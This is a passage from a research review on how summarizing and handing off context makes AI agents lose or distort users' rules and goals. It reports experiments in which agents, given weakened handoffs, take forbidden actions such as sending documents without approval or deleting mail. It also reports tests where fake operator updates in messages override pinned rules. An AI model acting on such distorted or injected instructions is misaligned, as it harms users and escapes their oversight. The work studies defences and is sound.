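In an invented example, the fit for difficulty gives $I = 6$ and $s = 0.4$. A text that starts at 5 years of schooling ends at 8, and one that starts at 20 ends at 14. If the same line held for another 50 steps, the two would reach 9.2 and 11.6. The gap shrinks to 40% each time, and both texts approach the value that the line leaves unchanged, $I/(1-s) = 10$. Perez and colleagues call this value the attractor's position, and they call $1-s$, here 0.6, its strength. At strength 0 the differences between the starting texts remain the same size, and at strength 1 the starting text has no influence on the final value.

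They found an attractor in this sense for every combination of model, instruction and property. The table shows how much attractor strength differed between instructions and between properties, with 95% credible intervals (the range that contains the true difference with 95% probability under their statistical model).

| Stronger attraction | Weaker attraction | Difference in strength |
|---|---|---|
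| Continue | Take inspiration | 0.08 to 0.28 |
| Continue | Rephrase | 0.22 to 0.42 |
| Take inspiration | Rephrase | 0.04 to 0.24 |
| Toxicity | Positivity | 0.13 to 0.36 |
| Toxicity | Difficulty | 0.13 to 0.36 |
| Toxicity | Length | 0.24 to 0.47 |

One starting text illustrates these differences. In an angry comment, a Vietnam veteran called someone an "ignorant, arrogant, hypocritical blow-hard" and insisted that they had never been friends. After 50 continuations by GPT-3.5, the comment had become a tribute to a dead friend. After 50 rounds of taking inspiration, it was a short essay on forming genuine connections. The rephrased version still complained about the accusation of lying and the remarks about Vietnam, but politely, and it now began "I need to end our friendship". Even when instructed to preserve the meaning, the model had replaced the denial of a friendship with the more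 usual situation of ending one.

"Continue" probably pulls harder because a continuation only has to follow on from the text, while a rephrasing has to preserve its meaning. Each model also passed on only its new text, so the second model in a "continue" chain never saw the original comment. To test whether the looser constraint matters, Perez and colleagues told Llama 3 8B to write a new text with changes ranging from "very minor" to "radical". Instructions that allowed more change produced stronger attraction for every property except length, which a request for small changes in content does not restrict. A higher temperature also strengthened attraction for rephrasing and inspiration, but not for continuing, where the model was already free.

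Perez and colleagues consider the rephrasing instruction the most relevant to summarization. But a compaction prompt leaves the model more freedom than a request to preserve the meaning, because the model also decides what is important. Compaction may therefore pull a text toward the model's defaults more strongly than rephrasing does.

Retelling pulls texts toward a particular level of toxicity more strongly than toward a particular length, probably for two reasons. First, companies all train their models against rude language. In a comparison of two models before and after this later training, the attraction for toxicity appeared stronger afterwards. Nothing comparable pushes every model toward one length. Over repeated retellings, GPT-3.5 and Llama 3 8B made texts shorter on average, while GPT-4o-mini and Mixtral made them longer. Second, most ordinary writing scores close to zero on toxicity,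 so nearly any change of subject brings a rude text's score close to zero too. Only five of the 20 starting texts were social media comments, so few were rude to begin with.

The first retelling often didn't predict the results later in the chain. When the task was to take inspiration from a text, Mistral 7B wrote less toxic texts than Llama 3 8B after one step, but after nine steps Llama's were much less toxic than Mistral's. Developers who choose a summarizer by looking at single summaries could therefore pick one that does worse when texts are summarized repeatedly.

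### What the straight line can and cannot show

The fit summarizes how much a measured property of the starting text still matters after 50 steps. It cannot show that the texts themselves have become alike, because two texts can have the same toxicity, length, difficulty and positivity and be about different things. An objective could also lose every rule without its scores on these four properties changing.

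A strength near 1 is also ambiguous. If each model in a chain ignored its input and wrote about something random, the final value would not depend on the initial one, and the fit would show a strong attractor at the average value of those random texts, even though the texts were not converging on any particular form. Errors in the starting scores also make the fitted line flatter than it should be, which looks like attraction.

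The line also assumes a single attractor. For the two Llama models, texts split into a positive group and a negative group. A straight line through such data can place the attractor between the groups, where few texts end. GPT-4's coin flips would cause the same problem, since most chains ended near 0 or 1 and almost none ended near the midpoint.

Finally, the calculation treats every later block of 50 steps as a repeat of the first. But the first block starts from human-written text, and later ones would start from model-written text, which a model may well change less. Perez and colleagues checked part of this by fitting the line to only the first ten steps and comparing its prediction with the outcome after 50. They judged by eye that the match was good.

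### Certainty moves to the middle and emotion fades

Ghafouri and Ferrara tested how retelling affects how certain a text sounds, which matters directly for objectives. They wrote ten versions of a short passage on artificial sweeteners and weight, with the same facts but increasing confidence. The most cautious used words such as "speculative" and "tentative", and the most confident used the phrase "biological certainty". The versions scored between 2.4 and 7.2 on a scale from 0 (highly hedged) to 10 (absolute certainty). The researchers ran each version through their 100-step chains 100 times.

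All ten versions converged on about 4.4. The gap between the highest and lowest averages fell from 4.81 points to 0.60. Hedged texts became firmer by 0.5 to 1.8 points, and confident texts became more cautious by 1.3 to 2.6. Texts that started out assertive still ended slightly higher on average (4.54) than those that started out hedged (4.29). The difference between the more cautious half of the versions and the more confident half shrank to 8% of its original size. In the terms of Perez and colleagues, that is an attractor with a strength of roughly 0.92 over 100 steps.

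This is the clearest case of convergence in the literature, because texts that started higher and lower on the scale both ended near 4.4. The result comes from only one model. It also covers only one topic, so it's hard to tell whether 4.4 is the tone the model uses for every topic or its estimate of how strong the evidence on sweeteners is. Repeating the test with a statement that everybody accepts and one that nobody accepts would help distinguish the two. If those retellings also ended near 4.4, the default would be one of tone.

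If the same thing happens to instructions, a retold request would lose emphasis as well as doubt. For example, "Probably useless, but I'm not sure" would sound firmer, and "never delete anything under any circumstances" would sound softer. Losing emphasis could matter, since agents in the simulated investment fund drifted less when the prompt stressed their goal. Nobody has measured how retelling changes the force of an instruction.

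Emotion changed differently from certainty. Ghafouri and Ferrara wrote five versions of a post about a new job, from flat to ecstatic. All five lost emotional intensity over the 100 steps, even the one that began with hardly any, and they ended between 1.1 and 3.7 on a seven-point scale. The post that began as the second most emotional ended below one that began with only mild feeling. This looks more like fading toward the bottom of the scale than movement toward a shared middle.

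A further test with emotions casts doubt on the idea that each model has one fixed set of defaults. Of the texts that expressed anxiety, 96% still did after 100 steps between AI agents. The researchers then asked the same model once to share the final text with a human reader. Only 27% still read as anxious, and 55% expressed hope. This one retelling for a different audience changed the texts more than the previous hundred had, so the end point depends on both the model and the instruction. Similarly, Perez and colleagues found that the attractor for positivity was lower for rephrasing than for the two freer tasks.

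### Paraphrases that repeat

Some chains never settle on one text. In *Unveiling Attractor Cycles in Large Language Models*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) had eight models paraphrase English sentences 15 times in a row, and the texts soon began to alternate between two forms. One original sentence, about the filibuster in the US Senate, described 51 senators "steamrolling the opposition". The seventh paraphrase had them "dominating the minority", the eighth had them "overpowering the minority", and the ninth returned to "dominating".

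The researchers compared each paraphrase with the one two rounds earlier and measured the share of characters that must change to turn one into the other. They averaged this share over the rounds and subtracted it from 1, so a value of 1 means that every paraphrase is identical to the one two rounds earlier. Among the models whose values are easiest to compare, the values ranged from 0.60 for Llama 3 70B to 0.86 for Qwen2.5-7B, with GPT-4o at 0.81.

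The theory of Bayesian learners rules out such cycles, because a learner always has some chance of keeping what the previous learner had. A model told to paraphrase has to change the wording, and the easiest change is often to undo the last one. When the researchers also showed the model the previous paraphrase and required a version different from both texts, it rotated among three forms.

Part of the result follows from the method. At each round, the researchers generated ten candidates and kept the most probable one, which removes most of the randomness. Any process without randomness that moves among a finite number of texts must eventually repeat itself. The experiment also shows how quickly this happens and how short the cycles are. Higher temperatures made the paraphrases differ more but did not break the cycle before the output turned to nonsense.

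Switching randomly among four prompts did not stop the convergence either, nor did alternating among GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, Llama 3 8B and Qwen2.5-7B. Paraphrases by other models also became more predictable to Llama 3 8B over successive rounds. The models therefore seem to share much of their default wording, and passing a task from one company's model to another's may not prevent this kind of convergence. Perez and colleagues got more mixed results when they alternated two models. The end point often, but not always, lay between those the two models reached on their own.

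The models with the strongest cycles tended to preserve the meaning best, so an objective could settle into a stock phrasing after a few summaries and still contain every rule.

### Style, belief and goals

People often describe this kind of drift as a model imposing its preferences on a text. "Preferences" can mean that the model has a usual way of writing, that it has expectations about what is true or typical, or that it would pursue certain outcomes if left to itself. The evidence is very different for each of these.

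The evidence that retelling pulls a text's style toward the model's defaults is fairly strong. Toxicity, positivity, difficulty, certainty and wording all moved toward the models' usual values in experiments by different groups with different models and instructions. But most of the models date from 2024 or earlier, and where the text ends up depends on the instruction. A change of style is usually harmless to an agent's objective, except where style carries information, as emphasis and doubt do.

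Defaults of belief are what the model expects the world to be like. Zhu and Griffiths measured these for numbers. In a chain of summaries, they would show up as ordinary details replacing unusual ones, as with Bartlett's boats or the project settings that reverted to the usual choices in *Facts as First Class Objects*. Acerbi and Stubbersfield (2023) provide older evidence about what models select. In *Large language models show human-like content biases in transmission chain experiments*, they gave an early version of ChatGPT stories from previous experiments with people. Like people, it favoured content that was negative, threatening, about social relationships or in line with gender stereotypes, as well as content that contradicted ordinary biology. They suggest that such content is widespread in the training data. Current models may not have the same biases, and favouring a stereotype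 when choosing what to retell is different from believing it.

A political lean would be another default belief, but the evidence suggests that retelling does not pull texts toward one. Ghafouri and Ferrara put texts with two arguments for and two against a policy through their chains. One policy concerned apartment buildings in areas of single-family homes, and the other concerned a controversial speaker at a university. Arguments in favour kept 19% of their content on average, and arguments against kept 20%. Persuasiveness made more difference, as strong arguments kept 25% and weak ones 14%. That gap was small or absent when an argument was retold alone, so the model was probably choosing among arguments when there were several. The study covered two issues and one model, so it cannot rule out a lean on other questions.

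If a summary changes "suggest what to delete" to "clean up the inbox", the simplest explanation is also a belief, not a preference for deleting mail. The model may expect people to ask for a clean inbox, just as it expects a man of 40 to live to about 80.

None of these experiments measured goals. The texts were news articles, abstracts, comments, arguments and posts, and no chain started from an instruction that the next model had to carry out. The closest evidence concerns behaviour. For example, some agents still refuse to disclose social security numbers after a summary omits the ban. These agents fall back on their training, but the experiments do not show that a model would write what it learned in training into a summary.

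The simulated investment fund offers another hint. With the plain system prompt, all the agents drifted further from the profit goal than from the low-emissions goal. The models may lean toward low emissions, or the pressure to abandon the profit goal may have been more persuasive. The agents could also see their original instructions throughout, unlike models in a retelling chain. A direct test would retell pairs of opposed objectives, such as maximizing profit and minimizing emissions, and check whether both chains end near the same one. It would also need to establish which goal the model picks when the instructions leave the choice open, and which goal people request more often. A chain would be evidence of a preference in the strong sense only if it moved toward the model's own choice and away from the more common request.

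## When the retold objective says something different

A distorted request looks complete but isn't what the user asked for, so checking which items it still mentions can miss the distortion. *When "Must" Becomes "Maybe"* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a handoff note that still mentions a missing security approval but calls it a formality that shouldn't hold up the deadline. The next agent acknowledges the missing approval and tries to send the document anyway.

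Retelling can change an objective by making a tentative aim firm, turning a description into an instruction, reducing several aims to one, or changing the scope. Few experiments have tested this with actual requests or rules, and most of those cover a single handoff. The evidence on long chains comes mainly from retellings of news stories, essays and posts, so applying it to objectives is an inference.

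In *A Study on Information Transmission and Transformation in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*, a student project at the University of Minnesota, Froemming-Aldanondo, Dickinson and colleagues (2025) passed problems through a branching network of GPT-4.1 agents and checked whether a model could still solve them. When the agents reworded the problems, all 80 answers were correct. When they explained them, 38 answers were correct, three were wrong, and the other 39 problems lacked the information needed for an answer. Information was lost far more often than it was distorted. A missing number makes a problem visibly unsolvable, but an agent can carry out an email request without noticing that it has lost a doubt or a condition.

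### Errors that build up when nothing should change

Translation is a useful test because the task doesn't call for leaving anything out. In *LLM as a Broken Telephone*, Mohamed, Geng and colleagues (2025) had small open-weight models translate English texts into another language and back 100 times, instructing them to preserve all of the meaning. The texts were 100 to 200 words long and came from book summaries, film scripts and news.

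In one news story, a lorry driver was fined after a load of slabs fell off the lorry on a bend and wrote off a passing car worth £50,000. After ten rounds of translation through Thai, a bus was fined $50,000 because a large rock had fallen from it. After 50 rounds, the bus received $50,000 in compensation because a rock had hit it. After 100 rounds, the compensation went to a small car, and there had been an explosion. Each version is a coherent accident report. A count of retained items would find the number 50,000 in all of them, although it changed from the value of a car to a fine and then to compensation.

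The researchers scored each new text by splitting it into single claims and having Claude 3.5 Sonnet check them against the original. Changes and additions lower this score, but omissions don't. The score fell slowly when the other language was French, German or Dutch, and faster with Vietnamese, Chinese and especially Thai. For news translated by Llama 3.1 8B, the average slope was −0.004 per round with French and −0.018 with Thai. For Mistral 7B, the slopes were −0.007 with French and −0.038 with Thai. These slopes are useful for comparing chains but don't describe a steady loss, since a perfect score falling by 0.038 per round would reach zero after about 26 rounds.

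Mohamed and colleagues point to the languages' similarity to English and to how much of each language was in the models' training data. They also contrast languages written in the Latin alphabet with the others, but the alphabet is probably not the main cause, since Vietnamese uses it and still did worse than French, German and Dutch.

The results also depended on which models and languages were in the chain. With French, alternating randomly between Llama and Mistral gave slightly worse results than using either alone. With Thai, the mixed chain fell between the two. Chains that went through both French and Thai in every round scored only 0.06 after ten rounds, and adding Chinese and German lowered the score to 0.05. That drop may not be due to the greater variety of languages, because the longer route also had five translations per round instead of three. When models rephrased news articles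 in English, the mixture of three models drifted furthest, and accuracy was still falling after 100 rounds.

These models have seven to nine billion parameters, and larger ones may do much better. Larger models have been tested on a related task, repeated editing. This task is relevant because agents often keep an objective in a file, such as a specification or task list, and edit it as they work.

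*LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate* (Laban, Schnabel and Neville, 2026) tested 19 models on real documents from 52 fields, using edits that can be exactly undone. For example, a model splits an accounting ledger into one file per expense category, and a fresh session merges the files back in date order. If both edits are correct, the result matches the original ledger. After ten such round trips, the documents scored 81% for similarity to the original with Gemini 3.1 Pro, 73% with Claude Opus 4.6 and 72% with GPT-5.4. The average across all the models was about 50%.

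A few severe errors caused most of this damage. Scores after the first round trip predicted later scores poorly. GPT-5 and Kimi K2.5 both scored about 91% after one round trip, but GPT-5 scored 48% after ten and Kimi scored 64%. Four of the models scored six points lower on average when given tools for reading, writing and running code.

The similarity score doesn't separate omissions from changes, so it can't show how much of the damage was distortion. Rearranging a whole ledger is also much harder than ticking off an item in a task list. Still, the results show that storing an objective in a file protects it only as long as models don't rewrite the file.

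### A tentative aim becomes firm

Retelling removes hedges early and makes cautious passages sound more certain, but this doesn't show that a guess about what the user wants becomes a firm aim.

One of the experiments on emotion by Ghafouri and Ferrara comes closer. They wrote five posts about leaving a job and moving to another city, each expressing a different emotion, and put them through the same 100-step chains. A judge model classified 68% of the final versions of the hopeful post as joyful and only 32% as hopeful. Hope concerns something that may happen, while joy usually concerns something that has happened. But the 68% overstates the change, because the judge had to choose one emotion. When it rated each emotion separately, hope and joy were equally strong in the final texts.

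Agents also add their own guesses. *Agents Cannot Hand Over What They Have Not Yet Understood* (2026) compared one agent that played eight lives and remembered all of them with a chain of eight agents that each played one life and inherited only a 300-character note. The paper reports that these notes accumulated guesses about what had ended a life. All six models learned less in the chain, and the notes did not preserve between 19% and 48% of what a model gained from its full history. If a note states a guess without a hedge, the next agent cannot tell the guess from something an earlier agent established.

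### A firm rule becomes optional

Certainty can also fall. Sun and colleagues tested this with actual rules, using invented office tasks that each contained a blocker, a condition that forbids an action until someone resolves it, such as a missing approval for sharing a document outside the company. A model with the full record first identified the blocker. A second model call wrote a handoff, and a third chose an action after seeing the handoff but not the full policy. The first call identified the blocker correctly in all 1,296 episodes of the main experiment, so any weakening happened later.

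The researchers varied how the handoff was produced. The table shows how often the handoff weakened or omitted the blocker and how often the last model then chose a forbidden action.

| Handoff | Blocker weakened or lost (%) | Forbidden action (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Copies the blocker unchanged | 0 | 0 |
| Cites a similar earlier case | 38 | 24 |
| Puts an existing plan before the blocker | 65 | 29 |
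| Repeats that the risk is low | 76 | 33 |
| Leaves the approval for the next agent to sort out | 77 | 61 |
| Compresses the text over several simulated steps | 97 | 32 |

The second column combines omission with distortion, but the paper also reports how often each part of the blocker was lost, which gives a lower limit for distortion alone. Among the handoffs that repeated that the risk was low, 64% lost the instruction to stop, but only 38% lost the unmet condition. So at least 26% mentioned the missing approval without presenting it as a reason to stop.

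In a further test, this difference affected behaviour. With damaged handoffs, the last model chose a forbidden action in 81% of episodes. The rate was still 73% when the researchers restored only the unmet condition, but it was 0% when they restored only the label that meant the agent should stop.

Part of this follows from the design, because the instructions told the last model to treat caveats as non-binding. The researchers also prompted models to produce these kinds of handoffs, so the rates don't show how often ordinary handoffs weaken a rule. In a smaller comparison with 48 episodes per condition, a light summary weakened or lost the blocker in 25% of cases and led to no forbidden actions. A handoff that the researchers called "normal" weakened or lost the blocker in every case and led to forbidden actions in 54%. The two procedures differed in several ways, so the comparison cannot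 show which of those differences caused the gap in results.

### A description becomes an instruction

Ghafouri and Ferrara also wrote a neutral text about how organizations manage personal data. It presents the views that broad access to data helps organizations work better, that it exposes people to misuse, and that data practices affect trust. They wrote that every approach involves trade-offs and made no recommendation.

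Over 100 retellings, instructional phrases such as "ensure" and "must balance" rose from 1.13 to 3.08 per 100 words, an increase of 172%. That percentage overstates the change. The original has 177 words, so it contains two such phrases. If the retold texts had shrunk to about 50 words, as the news article did, they would contain one or two. The instructions may have made up more of the text because other content disappeared.

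Other measures don't depend on length in this way. A judge model rated each text on a scale from 1 (presents views that people hold) to 5 (presents a framework for understanding the issue). The average rose from 1.33 to 3.29. The final texts also contained an average of 1.13 numbered or bulleted structures, while the original had none.

The judge separately rated how prescriptive each text was. The average score rose only from 1.04 to 1.88 out of 5, which Ghafouri and Ferrara take as a sign that the model changed the presentation without taking a side. However, the final scores varied widely, with a standard deviation of 1.46. The figures would be roughly the same if a quarter of the texts scored about 4 and the rest scored 1. Most chains probably stayed descriptive, while a minority ended in advice.

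The closest case with an actual objective is Wang and colleagues' inbox experiment, in which a single compaction produced a summary that turned suggestions into deletions.

### Several aims become one

An average of 0.91 of the three views in the privacy text remained after 100 retellings. The share of texts that acknowledged a trade-off fell from 100% to 59%. The researchers counted a view as present if at least two of its keywords appeared, so they may have missed some paraphrases.

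The texts kept an average of 0.91 views, so at most 45% can have kept two or more. Since 59% acknowledged a trade-off, at least 13% did so while keeping no more than one of the views people have to choose between. A retold request could similarly keep the phrase "balance the user's priorities" but lose the priorities.

The experiment with political arguments gives some indication of which considerations are likely to remain when an objective is retold. Persuasive arguments had an advantage mainly when they shared a text with weak ones. The argument that apartment buildings reduce emissions kept 34% of its tracked phrases when retold alone, but 14% when it shared a text with three other arguments. For the argument that a controversial speaker could damage a university's reputation, the figures were 38% and 15%. The figure for the free speech argument rose from 18% to 27%, and the one for the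 safety argument hardly changed. On average, sharing a text lowered retention by 15 percentage points for weak arguments and three for strong ones, although with only eight arguments that difference was not statistically significant.

Ghafouri and Ferrara classed an argument as strong if it invoked something people readily think of when debating the topic. If models treat a user's aims the same way, a familiar aim such as a tidy inbox would outlast an unusual one such as preserving evidence for a contract dispute. No experiment has tested whether this holds for aims.

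### The feeling behind a request

People also express priorities through emotion. Someone who writes that they were appalled when an assistant forwarded a client's letter gives a reason for a rule and shows how much it matters. When Ghafouri and Ferrara had posts retold in chains, anxiety, anger and joy each remained the main emotion 89 to 96% of the time, but disgust did only 4% of the time. The judge classified 61% of the final versions of the disgusted post as hopeful and 33% as anxious.

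Disgust involves a moral judgment, so this result suggests that a chain of retellings could remove the objection behind a rule and leave a general concern or even optimism. But each emotion had only one post, and the judge had to choose from a list of five emotions, so even a text that had become neutral would have received one of those labels.

Like the anxious texts, the angry ones often turned hopeful in the final retelling for a human reader, which lowered the share still angry from 94% to 59%. If the same happens to requests, a user who asks an agent to restate one may see a milder version than the one the agent is working from.

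### The scope changes

A change of scope can send an agent to the wrong object or reader, even if it then does the job correctly. *Lost in Delegation* (Stojanovska, Kirsten and colleagues, 2026) reports this happening when one model split a search task among others. The user asked for the release years of several titles, all of them books, though the prompt apparently didn't say so. One was *The Night We Met*, a 2026 novel. GPT-5 asked another copy of itself for the release year of Lord Huron's song of the same name, and the copy correctly answered 2015. For *The Calamity Club*, another 2026 novel, GPT-5 asked about a film. The searching model came across the right book three times but still guessed 1913.

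These errors depended on whether the model knew the book. When GPT-5 had to delegate every title, it often added the kind of work each one was. For books published before the end of its training data, 93% of these additions were correct, compared with 6% for newer books. When GPT-5 searched for the newer books itself, 63% of its additions were correct. Its accuracy on the newer books was 91% without delegation and 60% with it.

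This is both distortion and convergence. The model filled a gap in the request with a likely guess, and the next model treated the result as the request. A model that runs its own searches can still see the original prompt and the search results when it writes its answer, so it has more chances to correct a wrong assumption.

An omission can have the same effect. In one case from *AppSci-Bench* (2026), which tests whether models can build AI agents, Claude Opus 4.8 delegated the coding for a contract-review tool but left out the name of the field in which contracts would arrive, "file_data". The agent writing the code tried "content", "data" and "b64", and the finished tool never received the contract. The first summary of that job may have looked fine, since it lacked only one technical detail.

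Models can also give the right instruction to the wrong agent, which then has a well-formed task that nobody intended it to do. *PerspectiveGap* (2026) tested how well 27 models write separate prompts for agents with different roles, such as planning and coding. In one arrangement, which had two similar handoff instructions, the models sent one to the wrong role 24% of the time and the other 27%. In a closely related arrangement, the rates were 0.7% and 8%, but the models left the instructions out more often.

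### Would a person notice?

Ghafouri and Ferrara recruited about 200 people for each of several surveys. Some read an original text, and others read a version that had been retold 100 times, then once more for human readers. People who read the original article on the library renovation answered four factual questions with 81% accuracy, compared with 42% for the retold version. Almost nobody who read the retold version knew how many jobs the project would create or which councilman had opposed it, but 88% knew the share of residents in favour. Percentages usually disappeared from the chains within three steps, so the version they read may not have been typical.

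In a different survey, readers found the retold passages on sweeteners more credible and their level of confidence more appropriate. On a seven-point scale, credibility rose from 3.8 to 4.4 for the cautious passage and from 3.4 to 4.3 for the confident one. The surveys used different texts, so they don't show that the same readers trusted a text more while learning less from it.

Readers noticed some of the problems, finding the retold news article less informative and the retold privacy text less fair to different perspectives. Ratings of fairness to both sides fell from 6.5 to 4.5 for the text about a controversial university speaker. Readers' support for hosting the speaker hardly changed, but they were less confident in their view and gave more weight to safety.

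So a reviewer may notice that a summary is thin or one-sided but be reassured by its tone. The user who wrote the request can compare the summary with what they meant, but a colleague who takes over the job may have only the summary, like the people in the surveys.

### The email request, retold four times

The following retellings of the email request are invented to show how the separate effects could combine, and no model produced them. In the original, the user asked only for suggestions, banned deletion until they confirmed it, gave client messages priority over a tidy inbox, and called the booking-system mail "probably useless".

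> **First retelling.** Review the inbox and suggest what to archive or delete. Delete nothing until the user confirms, because some threads are evidence in a contract dispute. Client messages matter more than newsletters. Mail from the old booking system is useless.

Only the doubt about the booking system has gone. Hedges in the news article typically disappeared just as early.

> **Second retelling.** Review the inbox and suggest what to archive or delete. Keep client messages and delete mail from the old booking system. Check with the user about deletions where necessary.

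The remark about the booking system has become an instruction, just as background became advice in some of the privacy texts. The ban has become a check that the agent can skip, as happened to blockers in Sun and colleagues' handoffs. The reason for the ban has disappeared, so the agent has less information for judging when the check is necessary.

> **Third retelling.** Clean up the inbox by deleting booking-system mail and old newsletters. Check with the user where necessary.

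The user weighed tidiness against the risk of losing client mail, but the retold objective includes only tidiness. The newsletters, which the user was willing to keep, are now on the list for deletion. The closest measured effect is the drop from three views to fewer than one in the privacy text.

> **Fourth retelling, to another agent.** Delete booking-system mail, newsletters and other outdated messages from the user's email accounts.

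The scope has grown from one inbox to all the user's accounts and from two kinds of mail to anything outdated. Stojanovska and colleagues found that models added details in this way when delegating searches. The request also no longer includes any sign that the agent needs to ask, so the agent could carry it out without further questions.

Real summaries probably don't go wrong this quickly. The effects come from different models and texts, and some took 100 steps. In the SWE-chat sessions, the summaries contradicted only about 1% of the constraints. But that figure would exclude some of the changes above, because a judge could accept "check with the user where necessary" as a version of the ban.

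## Ways to keep an objective intact

Software can copy a passage exactly into each new context any number of times without losing anything. The developer still has to choose which passages to copy and notice when one no longer applies. If an objective is summarized instead, the developer can try to improve the summaries or reduce how many are needed.

### Copying the original request

*RECAP* keeps the system prompt and the user's task word for word through every compaction. Keeping the request makes the summary longer by the length of the request. The email request about the contract dispute is 54 words long, which adds little to a summary of several hundred tokens.

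None of these studies compared the same agent with and without a copy of the objective. RECAP keeps the copy in every compacted condition, so its improved scores come from training. There is good indirect evidence that the copy helps, since agents in ConstraintRot never broke a rule when the software kept the oldest message, which contained the rule.

A copy of the first message lacks any rules the user adds later, and it can also go out of date. Suppose the user first writes "delete whatever looks old" and an hour later "stop deleting things". After compaction, the agent still has the permission word for word, but it has the order to stop only if the summary kept it. If the user instead began with a ban and later approved some deletions, losing the approval does less harm, because the agent may simply ask again.

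Where a rule appears in the context matters too. Wang and colleagues also measured compliance without compaction, placing the rule at the start of a 100,000-token tool-use history. The table shows the percentage of compliant answers from three models.

| Model | No rule | Rule at the start of the full history | Rule after a summary, just before the question |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | 46.1 | 65.1 | 98.3 |
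| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 44.5 | 45.7 | 99.9 |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 37.9 | 39.3 | 99.4 |

A rule at the start of a long history helped gpt-oss-120b somewhat and the two smaller models hardly at all. A request copied to the top of a fresh context is close to the agent's next action at first, but it may be 100,000 tokens away by the next compaction. Software could periodically repeat the request near the end of the context, though none of these experiments tested how often it would need to do so.

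### Pinning rules

Chen proposes a similar method for rules, called constraint pinning. The software stores each rule where compaction doesn't affect it. After every compaction, it inserts the rules word for word into the new context and checks that the context still conveys them. In ConstraintRot, the pinned text took about 47 tokens, less than 0.5% of a 10,000-token history. Pinning reduced the share of episodes with a broken rule from 30% to 0% across the seven models. The rate was also 0% with each of the four compaction methods Chen tried.

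An agent that refused every request would also score 0%, so Chen tested seven permitted variants of the forbidden requests, such as emailing someone inside the company or spending less than the limit. Pinning the rule did not make the agents overcautious. Three models completed 99% of 84 such requests with the rule pinned, compared with 90% when the rule was in the full history.

Putting the rule in the system prompt worked equally well, but only the developer can do that. Chen also tried a prompt that marks text from outside sources as untrusted data. Agents still broke the rule in 43% of episodes, about the same as the 40% without any defence, because the prompt cannot restore a rule that the summary has dropped.

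Chen also looked for cases where pinning fails. Agents never broke the relevant rule when the software pinned 15 irrelevant rules alongside it, and they broke it in only 2% of runs when a tool's output falsely announced that the rule had been withdrawn. They broke it in 17% of 60 runs when a recent message posed as an update from the operator, the organization running the agent, and claimed to replace the pinned rules. Adding a note that nothing in the conversation could override the rule lowered this to 10%, a difference of about four runs. Chen argues that a model cannot reliably tell a real update from a fake one when both are text in its context, so genuine updates need a separate channel.

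Pinning a rule also does not correct a distorted task goal, which may be why some agents in the inbox experiment still deleted mail after the user repeated the ban. If the software copied the request as well, the request would contradict the summary, and nobody has tested which one the agent would follow.

### Extracting rules into a list

Each ConstraintRot session opens with a message that states the rule, so the rule is easy to find, but real users mention rules in passing, among other requests. Wang and colleagues built an extractor to find such rules, using Qwen3.5-9B, a small open-weight model.

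The extractor reads each user message as it arrives. It also receives the assistant's previous message, which it needs for phrases such as "do that going forward", and the list of rules so far. The prompt asks whether an instruction would still apply if the user asked an unrelated question several turns later. If that isn't clear, the extractor leaves the instruction out. Otherwise it adds a one-sentence version to the list, unless the list already has an equivalent. At compaction, the software places the list $S$ after the summary:

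$$\hat H = C(H) \oplus S.$$

The list contained 95.1% of the inserted constraints for research histories, 93.7% for tool use and 90.3% for chats. Compliance rose from about 54% to between 93 and 96%. This was at most 2.2 points below the level the models reached when the rule itself came just before the question. Reading all the user messages in a 100,000-token history took 0.03 seconds for research histories, which have a single user message, and at most 13 seconds for chats.

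Action constraints, such as a ban on sending email, were the hardest for the extractor to find. It found 82.7% of them in the chat histories, compared with 94.7% of preferences. Missing an action constraint usually does more harm than missing a preference for metric units.

These results may be optimistic. In the default setting, the inserted constraints began with "For the rest of this session", which almost tells the extractor that the instruction lasts. The published figures also measure how many of the inserted constraints the extractor found, not how many other sentences it wrongly added. Over a long chat, the extractor could fill the list with one-off corrections that then restrict the agent for the rest of the session.

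### Recognizing a rule and knowing when it ends

Summer Yue's instruction, "don't action until I tell you to", shows how hard it is to recognize a rule. It concerned a single job and arguably would not apply to an unrelated question several turns later, so an extractor that follows its prompt strictly might discard it. The extractor might also discard many of the scope exclusions in the SWE-chat sessions, such as leaving a certain file alone during one change. Wang and colleagues report extraction results only for the constraints they inserted themselves, not for the GitHub collection, where the rules belong to one task.

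A looser test would catch more of these rules but also add more false ones. It might be better to test whether the agent could still break the instruction later in the session. A request to reply in French just this once would fail that test after the agent replied, while Yue's ban would pass until she gave permission.

The extractor also reads only user messages, so it would miss rules in the agent's memory or in a tool's output, which compaction can remove. But if it read those sources too, any email or web page the agent opened could add a rule.

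Removing rules is even harder, because the extractor only adds to its list. It has no step for rules that the user changes or revokes, or whose scope has ended. If the user raises a spending limit from $100 to $200, the list may end up with both limits, or the extractor may treat the new one as a duplicate and leave it out. If the user writes "yes, delete those newsletters", the list still contains the ban on deletion, and the approval may appear only in the summary.

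An extractor that handled such changes would have to compare each new message with the rules already on the list and decide whether it replaces a rule, narrows it or makes a one-time exception to it. It would also have to accept changes only from the user. The software can enforce this without a model's judgment, because user messages and tool results reach it separately. A developer could show users the current list and let them correct it.

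### Prompts, earlier compaction and the choice of summarizer

Asking the summarizer to preserve constraints is easy but unreliable. OpenCode asks for constraints, but they were still lost in the ProgramBench runs. Wang and colleagues added an instruction to preserve them to the Anthropic prompt, and the chat summaries still left out most rules.

That instruction raised compliance by 11 points for gpt-oss-120b and 15 for Qwen3-30B-A3B. The gains would have been about 9 and 13 points if every additional rule in the summary had worked as well as a rule placed just before the question. Rules in the summary therefore seem to work well, at least immediately after compaction.

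Compacting earlier keeps more of the rules each time but requires compacting more often. The table estimates the combined effect for a rule at the start of 100,000 tokens of tool use. The first row uses the best retention that Wang and colleagues measured at 10,000 tokens, and the others use gpt-oss-120b with the Pi prompt. The last column assumes that every compaction loses the same share.

| Compact every | Retention per compaction | Compactions | Retention at the end |
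|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 tokens | About 90% | 10 | 35% |
| 50,000 tokens | 59% | 2 | 35% |
| 100,000 tokens | 36% | 1 | 36% |

On this assumption, compacting earlier has no benefit. Doing so would help if later summaries lost a smaller share than the first, as they did in some of the repeated-compaction experiments.

Frequent compaction can also lower some models' task scores. *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* tested agents on PaperBench, in which they try to reproduce published machine-learning research. GPT-5.3-Codex scored 0.38 when it compacted at 160,000 tokens and about 0.60 at 260,000 or more.

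A developer can also use a different model as the summarizer, such as GLM-5.1, whose summaries worked well for every agent in Chen's tests. Developers would need to choose one by measuring how well it keeps rules, because general ability is a poor predictor of that.

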